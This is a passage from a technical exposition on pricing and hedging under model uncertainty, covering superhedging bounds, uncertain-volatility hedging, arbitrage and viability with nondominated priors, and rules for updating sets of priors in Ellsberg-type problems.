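When a flat period is possible, the $10 and $20 limits on the call's price are each the cost of a portfolio. Someone who has sold the call can hold the $20 portfolio that replicates it in the two-state market. This portfolio is worth $50 if the share ends at $100, $25 if it ends at $62.50 and nothing if it ends at $25. The call pays $50, $12.50 or nothing in those cases, so the portfolio always covers it, and no cheaper portfolio does. A claim's superhedging price is the smallest sum from which trading can cover the claim in every case considered possible. One share bought with a $40 loan costs $10 and never pays more than the call, so anyone who could buy the call for less than $10 would have an arbitrage.

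Superhedging requires a list of possible cases but no probabilities for them. The superhedging price still equals the highest discounted expected payoff over the martingale measures that fit the list. In the example, the call's value under these measures is 10 + 20h dollars, where h is the probability of a rise, and it approaches $20 as h approaches one half.

Restrictions on trading can raise the superhedging price. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints*, study markets with finitely many states where nobody may sell the share short. The superhedging price is still a highest expected value, but over a larger set of measures, because the share's expected return may be lower than the safe return. Take the two-state version of the $50 share and a put, the right to sell it for $50, which pays $25 after a fall. The put costs exactly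 $10 if short sales are allowed. If they are banned, a seller must hold $20 in bonds to be sure of covering the payoff.

### Hedging when volatility can change

In 1995 Marco Avellaneda, Arnon Levy and Antonio Parás applied superhedging to a share whose volatility can change at any time to any value within a fixed band. Terry Lyons published a similar model the same year. With the interest rate set to zero, four steps lead from the seller's problem to an equation.

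1. Let V(t, S) be the money the seller keeps at time t when the share price is S. She holds Δ shares, where Δ is the slope of V in S.
2. If volatility is σ, then over a short time dt the value V changes by (∂V/∂t) × dt + Δ × dS + ½ × σ² × S² × Γ × dt, where Γ, the second derivative of V in S, measures how curved V is.
3. Her shares bring in Δ × dS. Compared with V, she is therefore ahead by −(∂V/∂t + ½ × σ² × S² × Γ) × dt.
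4. This amount must not be negative for any volatility in the band. The cheapest V makes it exactly zero for the worst volatility.

The result is

∂V/∂t + ½ × S² × [maximum over σ in the band of σ² × Γ] = 0,

with V equal to the claim's payoff at the end. Where Γ is positive, the highest volatility is the worst for the seller. Where Γ is negative, the lowest is. Replacing the maximum by a minimum gives the lower price bound.

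The value of an ordinary call curves upward at every share price, so the seller's worst case is always the highest volatility in the band, and the equation becomes the Black–Scholes equation at that volatility. With a band from 10 to 30 per cent, the one-year call on a share at 100 has an upper bound of 11.92 and a lower bound of 3.99.

Suppose instead that a bank sells a call spread by selling a call with a strike of 90 and buying one with a strike of 110. It owes nothing if the share ends below 90, the excess over 90 if it ends between the strikes, and 20 if it ends above 110. The worst-case price is higher than the spread's value at any constant volatility between 10 and 30 per cent. Those values range from 8.87 at 30 per cent to 9.76 at 10 per cent.

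A simplified market with two half-years shows why. The share starts at 100 and moves to 90 or 110 in the first half-year. In the second it rises or falls with equal chances, by 10 if the market is calm and by 20 if it is turbulent. The spread's expected payoff after six months is:

| Share price after six months | Calm second half | Turbulent second half |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15 | 10 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |

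The spread is worth 10 today if the second half is calm wherever the share stands, and also 10 if it is turbulent wherever the share stands. But if the market is calm after a rise and turbulent after a fall, the spread is worth (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. After a rise, the buyer is nearly sure of the full 20, and a calm market protects that payoff. After a fall, she will probably get nothing, and only a large move can help her.

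The seller can cover herself for exactly 12.5. She first holds a quarter of a share, which leaves her with 15 after a rise and 10 after a fall, and then holds half a share in either case. If the second half follows the worst pattern, she ends with what she owes. Otherwise, she has 5 left over.

In the continuous model, one prior sets volatility at 10 per cent for the first six months, and after that at 10 per cent if the share is above 100 and 30 per cent if it is below. The spread is worth about 10.5 under this prior, and priors that switch more often give higher values. The worst-case price is still below 16.06, the amount the bank would need to hedge the two calls separately. That amount is 17.01 for the call it sold, valued at 30 per cent volatility, less 0.95 for the call it bought, valued at 10 per cent. Hedging the two together is cheaper because volatility cannot be high and low at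 the same moment.

The bound in this example also depends heavily on which priors are in the set. If volatility is unknown but constant, a bank that can watch the price continuously learns it almost at once, and 9.76 is enough to cover the spread. The higher figure comes entirely from priors under which volatility changes during the year.

The volatility band is still a judgment, and a seller who charged 11.92 for the ordinary call loses money if volatility turns out to be 40 per cent.

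### Bounds from quoted options

Quoted option prices can replace the band. Suppose the market quotes one-year calls on the share at 13.59, 7.97, 4.29 and 2.15 for strikes of 90, 100, 110 and 120. These are the Black–Scholes prices at 20 per cent volatility, but the bounds below use only the quotes.

A call with a strike of 105 never pays more than half a call with a strike of 100 plus half a call with a strike of 110, so it cannot cost more than (7.97 + 4.29)/2 = 6.13. It never pays less than one and a half calls with a strike of 110 minus half a call with a strike of 120, so it cannot cost less than 5.36. Trading the call at a price outside that range would be an arbitrage whatever the share did. Hedging with shares alone, assuming volatility stays between 10 and 30 per cent, gives a wider range, from 2.06 to 9.88.

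The method also works for claims that depend on the share's path. David Hobson found such bounds for lookback options in 1998, and later did the same for barrier options with Haydyn Brown and Chris Rogers. Consider a claim that pays 1 if the share reaches 120 at any time in the year. Its seller can buy one twentieth of a call with a strike of 100, for 0.40. If the share reaches 120, she sells one twentieth of a share short. If it then ends at a price S above 100, the call pays (S − 100)/20 and the short sale earns (120 − S)/20, for a total of 1. If it ends below 100, the short sale alone earns more than 1. The claim is therefore worth at most 0.40. Without the options, she would have to buy 1/120 of a share for 0.83 and sell it at 120. The Black–Scholes value at 20 per cent volatility is 0.33.

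Researchers call such bounds model-independent. Burzoni and colleagues point out that the bounds still depend on a model, because someone chooses the list of possible states and treats a payoff as better when it is higher in every state.

### A common ranking in place of a common prior

A price that allows no arbitrage might still be one that no economy would produce. Harrison and Kreps ruled this out for markets with a reference probability. Burzoni and colleagues replace the probability with something weaker, a ranking of payoffs that everyone in the market accepts but that may leave many pairs unranked. Each person has her own complete preferences, which never contradict the shared ranking and favor diversification.

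The theory has two more ingredients. One is the set of net trades, the payoffs that people can reach by trading from nothing. The other is a set of relevant claims, which are payoffs that the common ranking places above zero and that somebody would really want. An arbitrage is a net trade that is at least as good as some relevant claim under the common ranking. A market is viable if one can imagine a group of people such that

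- none of them prefers any net trade to doing nothing, and
- for every relevant claim, at least one of them strictly prefers it to nothing.

By the first theorem, a market is viable exactly when it is strongly free of arbitrage, which also rules out sequences of trades that come ever closer to an arbitrage. A sublinear expectation is the highest expected value over a set of distributions. By the second theorem, a market is viable exactly when there is a sublinear expectation E, with a mild continuity property, under which every net trade has a value of at most zero and every relevant claim has a value above zero. The largest such E is the superhedging price.

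One half of the first theorem is that a viable market has no arbitrage. If a net trade were at least as good as a relevant claim, the person who wants that claim would also want the trade, so the market would not be viable. To prove the other half, Burzoni and colleagues define a risk-neutral person for each martingale measure. She holds that measure as her belief, so she expects no gain from any net trade. If there is no arbitrage, every relevant claim has a superhedging price above zero. That price is the highest of these people's valuations, so at least one of them wants the claim.

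### The Ellsberg market

Burzoni and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an urn of red and black balls in which the proportion of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. A claim pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and people can buy it at 0.6 and sell it at 0.4.

A claim pays 1 if the ball is red, and can be bought at 0.6 and sold at 0.4. Someone who buys λ claims and sells μ gains 0.4λ − 0.6μ if the ball is red and 0.4μ − 0.6λ if it is black. For neither amount to be negative, we need λ ≥ 1.5μ and μ ≥ 1.5λ, so λ and μ must both be zero and there is no arbitrage. A risk-neutral person whose probability of red is p wants neither to buy nor to sell exactly when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Such people support the market, and their probabilities are its martingale measures. The sublinear price of any payoff is the higher of its expected values at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. Bets on red and black therefore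 cost 0.6 each, but the two together cost 1 because they pay 1 for certain.

One maxmin agent with the whole range of priors would also support this market. Neither trade has a positive lowest expected gain, and she values a bet on red and a bet on black at 0.4 each. If the range instead runs from 0 to 0.6, with a selling price of 0, she values the bet on red at zero. She then no longer prefers it to nothing, so the second condition for viability fails.

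The same argument applies to any set of priors that disagree on null events. Suppose event A has positive probability under one prior and probability zero under another. A is not polar, so a bet on it is relevant. The maxmin agent evaluates the bet under the prior that gives A probability zero, so she is indifferent between the bet and nothing. She can therefore support the market on her own only if all her priors are equivalent.

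A single Bayesian can support the urn market with the range from 0 to 0.6, for example with a probability of 0.3. No single Bayesian can support a market when the set of priors is nondominated. Every relevant claim would have to be worth something to her, so her null events would have to be exactly the polar ones, and her prior would then be a reference probability. For uncertain volatility, Burzoni and colleagues therefore use many Bayesians, one for each volatility process. This somewhat weakens the economic interpretation, because the theorem shows that such prices could arise among people who are each sure of a different prior, rather than from a single investor who is unsure.

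### What each ranking implies for prices

The stronger the common ranking, the more the theorems reveal about prices. For frictionless markets, Burzoni and colleagues obtain the following results.

| Everyone agrees that X is at least as good as Y if | The market is viable exactly when |
|---|---|
| X has at least the expected value of Y under one prior P | P is itself a martingale measure, so every asset has the safe expected return under P |
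| X pays at least as much as Y with probability one under P | some martingale measure is equivalent to P |
| X pays at least as much as Y quasi-surely | some set of martingale measures has the same polar events as the priors |
| X pays at least as much as Y with probability one under almost every prior, judged by a second-order prior | some martingale measure is equivalent to the average prior |
| X pays at least as much as Y in every state | some set of martingale measures gives each state positive probability under at least one of them |

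They read the rows as versions of the efficient market hypothesis, Eugene Fama's idea that prices reflect all available information. The first row is the oldest version, in which no asset has a higher expected return than the safe one. The second is the theorem of Harrison and Kreps. In the fourth row the second-order prior takes the place of a reference probability, so a single measure is again enough.

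The measures in the third row may be only finitely additive. Such a measure can assign probability zero to each event on an infinite list and still assign probability one to at least one of them occurring. This makes it implausible as anyone's belief, and the repairs to the theory are partly meant to exclude such measures.

Suppose people agree that a payoff X is at least as good as a payoff Y only when X has at least the expected value of Y under every prior in a set. Then in a viable market all the martingale measures lie inside that set. In the paper's example, the priors over four states are (p, ½ − p, ¼, ¼), with p from 1/6 to 1/3, and people can exchange a payoff in the first state for an equal one in the second. The only martingale measure is the prior with p = ¼, which gives each state probability ¼.

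The choice of relevant claims also determines what counts as an arbitrage. Suppose a trade never loses and gains only if the share ends at exactly 105. It is an arbitrage if a gain in one state is enough, but not if the gain must occur over a whole range of prices. Other definitions require a gain in every state, or a gain of at least some fixed amount in every state. Burzoni and colleagues fit all these definitions into one framework. In their volatility example, one can also count a claim as relevant only if it is worth something to a maxmin agent who is slightly unsure of the volatility. A bet that realised volatility will fall in a range around 20 per cent is then relevant, but a bet that it will be exactly 20 per cent is not.

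### What fails without domination

With one prior, the harder direction of the Harrison–Kreps theorem derives a pricing measure from the absence of arbitrage. In infinite models, this step usually relies on the Kreps–Yan theorem. Take the set of all payoffs that people can obtain at no cost, together with every payoff worse than one of these. Suppose that no positive payoff is in this set or is a limit of payoffs in it. If the space of claims has the Kreps–Yan property, then a single linear pricing rule assigns a price of zero or less to every payoff in the set and a price above zero to every positive payoff.

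Liebrich, Maggis and Svindland (2020) prove in *Model Uncertainty* that, for the usual spaces of claims, this property holds exactly when the set of priors is dominated. It fails, for example, when volatility is constant but unknown, between 10 and 30 per cent. For each volatility in that interval, consider a claim that pays 1 if realised volatility equals that number. Each claim is certain to pay under one of the priors, so its price would have to be positive. But at most one of the claims pays, so any finite number of them together cost no more than a sure payment of 1. By the same counting argument that rules out a reference probability, only countably many of the claims can then have positive prices, but the interval contains uncountably many volatilities.

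The market may still be free of arbitrage. It has sublinear prices that give every one of these claims a positive value. It also has many linear prices, but each of them gives some of the claims the value zero.

Liebrich and colleagues call a prior supported if it has a territory, meaning an event that is certain under that prior and such that any subset of it that is null under that prior is polar. With constant volatility, the territory of the 20 per cent prior is the event that realised volatility is 20 per cent. Certain other results, used to maximise expected utility, hold exactly when supported priors with the same polar events can replace the original set.

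Each prior yields its own hedge, but a trader needs a single strategy that agrees with each of these hedges under the corresponding prior. Liebrich and colleagues show that every consistent family of such hedges can be glued together if and only if the priors have supported replacements and, in addition, every bounded collection of claims has a least claim that is quasi-surely at least as large as all of them.

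### Repairs

In discrete time, Bruno Bouchard and Marcel Nutz recovered most of the classical theory in 2015 without a reference probability. They define an arbitrage quasi-surely, as a strategy that has zero probability of loss under every prior and a positive probability of gain under at least one. They prove that no arbitrage exists exactly when, for every prior P in the set, there is a martingale measure Q that is dominated by some prior in the set and whose null events are all null under P. They also prove that the superhedging price is the highest expected value of the claim over these measures, and that a cheapest hedge exists. The measures are ordinary, countably additive probabilities. The results allow trading at the start in a finite number of quoted options.

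Because the usual separation arguments fail, Bouchard and Nutz solve the problem for one period and then proceed date by date. *P-Sensitive Functions and Localizations* (Langner and Svindland, 2026) gives a one-period proof that shows why the one-period case is so much easier.

1. Suppose there is no arbitrage. Every portfolio whose gain is not always zero then loses with positive probability under some prior, and so do all portfolios close to it under the same prior.
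2. With finitely many assets, finitely many priors are enough to catch every such portfolio. Their average is a single prior under which there is no arbitrage.
3. Now take a claim and a price x strictly between its lower bound and its superhedging price. Adding the claim to the market at price x creates no arbitrage, so step 2 gives one prior for the enlarged market.
4. The one-prior theorem then gives a martingale measure under which the claim's expected value is x. Letting x rise to the superhedging price shows that single priors, or mixtures of a few, already come as close to that price as one likes.

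For example, suppose a share costs 100 and can end at any price from 50 to 150, and interest is zero. For each final price, the set of priors contains one that assigns it probability 1, and the set also contains all mixtures of these priors. This set is nondominated. The superhedging price of a call with a strike of 100 is 25, which is the 50 paid for half a share less a loan of 25. The call's expected payoff is also 25 under the single prior that gives 50 and 150 equal chances.

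This shortcut is not available in continuous trading. Klein and Köstenberger (2026), in *Can the L^1-L^∞ Duality Be Restored for Non-Dominated Families of Probability Measures?*, enlarge the collection of events instead. With one prior, the bounded claims are exactly the continuous linear functions on the space of measures dominated by that prior. Mathematicians use this duality to find limits of sequences of claims, and so prove that a best hedge or a best statistical test exists. With a nondominated set of priors, the duality can fail because the model contains too few events. In the example with one prior for each share price, the union of one event from each prior's territory can be any set of prices, including sets to which the standard theory assigns no probability.

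Klein and Köstenberger start with priors that have disjoint supports and add to the collection of events every union formed by picking one event within each support. Each original prior gives positive probability to only countably many supports, so its probability for a new event is the sum of its probabilities for the pieces in those supports. Klein and Köstenberger prove that this enlargement, together with the sets that differ from events only by null sets, is the smallest that restores the duality.

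Their construction covers

- infinite sequences of observations from any model whose parameters such a sequence would reveal, such as normal variables with unknown mean and variance;
- the Black–Scholes model with unknown constant volatility and drift, where the territories belong to the volatilities because priors that differ only in drift are equivalent;
- the two-state market in which the up and down factors and the probability of a rise each lie in an interval.

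It does not cover every set. Suppose each prior spreads half its probability evenly over the numbers between 0 and 1 and puts the other half on a list of single points. Some territory would then have to contain uncountably many points, and its owner would have to assign each of them a positive probability, which is impossible.

The Black–Scholes case they work out is also the one that matters least to a trader, since continuous observation soon reveals a constant volatility. They suggest that earlier work by Samuel Cohen and by Liebrich and colleagues would extend it to changing volatilities. Enlarging the collection of events also does not restore a single pricing rule. Any reference probability for the larger collection would also be one for the smaller, which has none, so the set of priors remains nondominated and the Kreps–Yan property still fails.

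### Equilibrium with sublinear prices

In the theorems of Burzoni and colleagues, the sublinear price only marks the limits of arbitrage. In *Equilibria under Knightian Price Uncertainty* (2019), Patrick Beissner and Frank Riedel let people trade at such prices. A person can afford a consumption plan if the highest expected value of the plan minus what she owns, taken over a set of pricing measures, is at most zero. Buying a plan in pieces never saves money, because under a sublinear price the whole never costs more than its parts combined.

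Beissner and Riedel prove that an equilibrium exists under weak conditions, but it usually leaves some beneficial risk sharing undone. Suppose Ann owns 10 units if it rains and 9 if it is dry, and Ben owns 9 and 10. Both think rain has a probability of one half and have logarithmic utility. At a single price of one half for each state, they would swap half a unit and each consume 9.5 in either state. Now suppose the pricing probability of rain can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and each trade is priced at its highest expected value over that range. Giving up half a unit in the rain for half a unit in the dry costs Ann 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and Ben's side of the swap costs him the same, so neither can afford it. For each unit Ann gives up in the rain, she could get at most two thirds of a unit in the dry, which is less than she would accept. They therefore do not trade, although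 both would gain from the swap.

Burzoni and colleagues suggest banks as the source of the two quoted prices, since banks run stress tests on their models and arrive at an interval of prices rather than a single one.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

If competitors sell the one-year call at 7.97, nobody will pay a trader the superhedging price of 11.92, and wider sets of priors raise that price further. Ernst Eberlein and Jean Jacod showed in 1997 that in a large class of models with jumps, the absence of arbitrage allows a call's price to lie anywhere between trivial limits. When the strike equals the share price and the interest rate is zero, these limits are zero and the share price. To be sure of covering the call, the seller would have to buy the share.

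The objection is strongest for a seller who hedges with shares alone. Adding the four quoted options cut the price range for the call with a strike of 105 from 7.82 to 0.77, and halved the upper bound for the claim that pays if the share price reaches 120. In 1996 Avellaneda and Parás extended the uncertain-volatility model to a seller who first buys quoted options and then superhedges only the remainder. A bank can also use the bound to set its reserves and charge the market price, as Cont proposed for his own measure of model uncertainty.

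Hedging with options works less well when the claim depends on features that option quotes barely constrain. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that quotes for every strike at one date determine the distribution of the share price on that date. The quotes do not determine how the price gets there. In the two-month example, the knock-out call could cost anything from 0 to 1 even though both models matched every quote.

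John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo proposed another way to narrow the range in 2000. They exclude prices that would offer either an arbitrage or a very high expected gain relative to the risk. Their bounds are much tighter, but calculating an expected gain requires a prior.

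## Learning and consistency over time

A trader who hedges a claim for a year receives news every day, and the news should change the priors she takes seriously. With a single prior, she can use Bayes' rule. She then carries out the plan she made at the start (dynamic consistency), and outcomes that can no longer happen do not affect her choices (consequentialism). With a set of priors, these two properties often conflict.

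### Updating prior by prior

The most common rule applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set separately. Suppose Ellsberg's bettor knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red and that between 15 and 45 are black. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow before she chooses between red and black. If it is not yellow, the chance of red is 30/45, or 2/3, with 15 black balls in the urn, and 30/75, or 0.4, with 45. The chance of black runs from 1/3 to 0.6. With maxmin and utility equal to money, her values for the bets are:

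| Situation | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news, if yellow pays nothing | $33 | $17 |
| Before the news, if yellow pays $100 either way | $50 | $67 |
| After she hears that the ball is not yellow | $40 | $33 |

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) uses an example to show that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. An urn holds a known number of red balls and a known total of black and yellow balls, in unknown proportions. If yellow pays $100 either way, an ambiguity-averse bettor plans to bet on black rather than red. After she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, she bets on red instead. The yellow prize had hedged her bet on black, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, and the news removes that hedge.

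Another rule, maximum likelihood, keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. Here that is the prior with 45 black balls, so she bets on black. This keeps her plan if yellow pays $100 but breaks her plan to bet on red if yellow pays nothing. Under any rule that depends only on the news, she makes the same choice in both cases, so she breaks one of the plans unless the rule leaves her indifferent.

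The unanimity rule avoids the problem. If every updated prior favoured a switch after the news, every original prior would have favoured planning it in advance, because the switch changes nothing if the ball is yellow. Beissner and Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove that traders with Bewley's preferences who update prior by prior keep to their plans. If they can reach every payoff by trading over time, the market outcome is also efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. But no rule that satisfies Bayes' rule can both guarantee this consistency and stop uncertainty from spreading to events whose probabilities people knew.

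### When evidence widens the range

Sometimes the range of probabilities widens whatever a person learns, which statisticians call dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with two coins. Let one coin be fair and let the other land heads with an unknown probability θ, anywhere from 0 to 1. The coins match with probability

½ × θ + ½ × (1 − θ) = ½,

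whatever θ is. If the fair coin lands heads, the coins match only if the other one also lands heads, so the probability becomes θ. If it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − θ. Either way, a known one half has turned into the whole range from 0 to 1. A maxmin bettor values a $1 bet on a match at 50 cents before she sees the fair coin and at nothing afterwards.

The bet on a match works like Raiffa's coin flip, because the fair coin decides which side of the unknown coin she backs. She is hedged until the fair coin lands, and then she holds an ordinary ambiguous bet, so the wider range of probabilities is less strange than it looks. It is harder to accept that she would pay not to see the result, for example if she expects to sell the bet for a cent once she has seen it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts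 with the familiar single-prior result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) proved in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* that, under prior-by-prior updating, dilation occurs only if the set contains a prior that makes the two events independent. In the example, this is the prior with θ equal to one half. If θ could only lie between 0.6 and 0.9, heads on the fair coin would make a match more likely under every prior, and tails would make it less likely.

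Prior-by-prior updating can also prevent learning. Suppose each prior puts all its probability on one value of θ, the probability of heads, with values ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If 70 of 100 tosses land heads, the range stays the same, a problem known as belief inertia. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior on 0.7, which treats θ as known after 100 tosses. A compromise is to keep every prior under which the observed tosses are at least a tenth as probable as under the best-fitting prior, which leaves a range from about 0.60 to 0.79. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares prior-by-prior updating with two rules from statistics, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, and proves that prior-by-prior updating always gives the widest range of the three.

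### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider restore consistency by restricting the set of priors. To test whether a set is rectangular,

1. take the probabilities that any one prior gives to what she will learn next;
2. for each thing she might learn, take the updated probabilities from any prior, which may be a different one each time;
3. combine them into a single distribution.

The set is rectangular if every distribution built this way already belongs to it.

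The bettor's set fails the test because combining its priors can contradict her knowledge that exactly 30 balls are red. The prior with 45 black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 5/6, and the prior with 15 gives red a probability of 2/3 once she knows the ball is not yellow. Together they give red a probability of 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, as if the urn held 50 red balls. Taking the first probability from the prior with 15 black balls and the second from the prior with 45 gives 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 18 red balls.

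If she adds all such combinations, the lowest probability of "black or yellow" is 4/9 and the lowest probability of "red or yellow" is 1/2. She now plans to bet on red when yellow also pays $100, and she keeps to that plan after the news. But the new plan reverses one of the Ellsberg choices that the set of priors was meant to explain.

Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who uses maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she updates prior by prior. The reason is that, with a rectangular set, the worst case separates into stages:

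value today = minimum over next-step probabilities m of [sum over possible news E of m(E) × worst expected utility given E].

The worst prior for today's plan therefore always agrees with the worst priors she will use after each piece of news, so she has no reason to change the plan.

The same enlargement raised the cost of covering the call spread from 10 to 12.5, because the rectangular set also contains the prior in which calm follows a rise and turbulence follows a fall.

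Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the bettor first learns whether the ball is red, her original set is rectangular. Rectangular sets also make it difficult to learn from repeated observations. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, the same on every toss. Two tosses then differ with probability 0.48 in either case. A rectangular set that allows for both values must let the probability of heads change between tosses, so the probability that the two tosses differ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. This prevents dilation only by making her uncertain from the start. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, proves more generally that a set of many priors cannot satisfy consequentialism if the order of observations is irrelevant under every prior in the set. Knox's alternative drops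 consequentialism and allows a wider class of sets.

Epstein and Schneider argue that the set of priors in the maxmin formula need not be the list of models the decision maker thinks possible, because it also reflects how she reasons backwards from future decisions. They find dynamic consistency appealing without qualification when her beliefs concern one step at a time, as with a random walk whose probability of moving up next lies between two limits. The uncertain drift in Chen and Epstein's model has this form.

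Similar restrictions apply beyond maxmin. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that under the usual stage-by-stage method, adding the same utility to every outcome never changes a ranking. If the agent also likes hedges in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, the preferences must be variational. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition much like rectangularity for the smooth model.

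### The case against ambiguity aversion

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft of the critique they published in 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein use such conflicts to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They ask how a person who makes those choices will respond to new information, and find each answer hard to defend.

She may fail to foresee her change of mind. Suppose she can have the bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 to choose between red and black after learning whether the ball is yellow, with yellow paying $100 either way. She pays the $1 because she plans to bet on black, but if the ball is not yellow, she switches to red. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up with $1 less than the free bet would have given her.

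If she does foresee it, she will refuse information. She values her position at $67 if she is committed to black. Learning whether the ball is yellow would lead her to choose red, which she now values at $50, so she would pay up to $16.67 not to be told.

Her remaining option is to stick to her plan, but then her choice depends on outcomes that did not happen. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing unless she pays in advance to raise its payoff to $100, which is worth up to $33.33 to her. If this costs $30, she pays and plans to bet on black, but if it costs $40, she does not pay and plans to bet on red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the yellow payoff is irrelevant, yet her choice between red and black still depends on whether she paid, a sunk cost that economics teachers tell students to ignore.

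### The replies

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that each of these patterns is reasonable within its own theory. A theory can combine any two of full freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. Epstein and Schneider restrict that freedom, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency.

He argues that the bettor refuses information to keep her ability to commit. In a modified version of the example, without news she must choose between "red or yellow", worth $50, and black alone, worth $17. If she could hear the news and commit in advance, she would bet on yellow after hearing "yellow" and on black otherwise. That plan is worth $67, so the information is worth $17 to her. Without commitment, she would switch to red after hearing "not yellow", which brings the value back to $50 and removes the gain.

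Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes is fighting an urge he did not choose, whereas the bettor can revise how she handles ambiguity. Siniscalchi replies that a theorist should study only preferences that a person still holds after reflection. That answers the charge of incoherence, but the bettor still pays $16.67 to avoid learning a true and relevant fact, and many people would count that as a reason to reconsider. The critique does not apply to the unanimity rule, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave aside.

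Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, accept that outcomes which did not happen may matter. Their bettor applies Bayes' rule only to priors that support her plan. If she planned to bet on black, she can keep the priors with at least 30 black balls. The chance of black is then at least 0.5, while the chance of red may be as low as 0.4, so she still bets on black. If she planned to bet on red, she can keep the priors with at most 30 black balls.

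A prior with exactly 30 black balls would support both plans, but such a prior does not always exist. Suppose she can also choose a sure $55 if the ball is not yellow, with the same payoff on yellow as before. Her original plans remain the best. To keep her plan to bet on red, her updated priors must all give red a chance of at least 0.55. To keep her plan to bet on black, they must all give red a chance of at most 0.45. No single set of updated priors can therefore support both plans.

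*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to the smooth and variational models. Hanany and Klibanoff defend it by arguing that someone choosing an updating rule in advance would choose a rule of this kind, since no other gives her a better outcome by her initial standards. Siniscalchi finds it troubling that the same person, with the same information about the same urn, may perceive different amounts of ambiguity in two problems. The objection seems fair if the updated set represents her beliefs, but weaker if it only serves to carry out her plan.

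Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use a related idea in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that they published online in 2020. After an event, their agent keeps each prior's original probabilities for the states that are still possible, and adds as a constant the utility that the prior expected from the branches that did not occur. She then rescales the whole set together, which does not affect her ranking. If yellow pays $100 and the urn holds b black balls, a bet on black is worth

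100 × b/90 + 100 × (60 − b)/90 = $67

for every b, while a bet on red may be worth only $50. She therefore keeps to black. The price is that she must specify what she would have received in the branches that did not occur.

### Worst cases before and after the data

Statisticians face the same choice when data cannot fully settle a question. In an example from *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026), a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal chances, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The planner also believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average. So if that effect averages −t when the study effect is −2, it averages t when the study effect is 2, with t between 1 and 3.

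Suppose the study's result is right three times in four. After a bad result the expected effect is −t/2, which is −1.5 at worst. After a good result it is t/2, which is 0.5 at worst. These worst cases average −0.5, so approving the policy regardless of the result looks worse than rejecting it. Yet before the study, every prior gave an expected effect of zero. The planner gets −0.5 because she uses t = 3 after a bad result and t = 1 after a good one, which amounts to using a prior she had excluded.

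Lim assumes that all the priors agree on the probabilities of the data, and proves when a planner can judge by the worst case after seeing the data without adding new beliefs about the effect. Roughly, she may be unsure about the effect within each range that the data cannot narrow further, but her beliefs about one range must not restrict her beliefs about another. The zero average breaks this condition because it makes her beliefs about the good case restrict her beliefs about the bad one. Lim recommends judging by the worst case after seeing the data only when the condition holds.

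### Events that some priors had ruled out

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed event, so it cannot update a prior that assigns that event zero probability. Epstein and Schneider avoid this problem by requiring every prior to assign positive probability to every event the agent might observe. Hanany and Klibanoff likewise update only on events that have positive probability under all the priors. They warn that if updating extends much beyond such events, there may be no rule under which the agent keeps to her plans.

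An investor has the same four priors about a share as before. Under A, the probabilities of a rise, a flat month and a fall are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and under B each is 1/3. Under C, a rise and a flat month each have probability 1/2, and under D a fall has probability 1. The investor then learns that the share did not fall, an event with probability zero under D. Peter Walley described two responses in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Under regular extension, she drops D and updates the other priors, so the probability of a rise lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Under natural extension, a single prior that gave the event probability zero is enough to leave her wholly uncertain, with a probability of a rise anywhere from 0 to 1.

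Natural extension can be defended, although it seems extreme. Suppose D stands for priors that give a fall a probability of about 0.999. Once a fall is ruled out, a prior that puts the remaining 0.001 on a rise gives a rise a probability of 1, and one that puts it on a flat month gives a rise a probability of 0. Updating these priors gives the full range from 0 to 1, so dropping D is safe only if its zero probabilities were exact.

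The argument for dropping priors is stronger for volatility. Suppose an investor has one prior for each constant volatility from 10 to 30 per cent and measures exactly 20 per cent. Every prior except the one for 20 per cent gave that measurement probability zero. If she drops those priors, she has learned the volatility, whereas under natural extension she would know nothing about it even though she has just measured it. Dropping priors also gives a simple answer for Epstein and Ji's investor, who holds one prior that rules out an event and another that gives it a probability of 1 per cent. If the event happens, she continues with the second.

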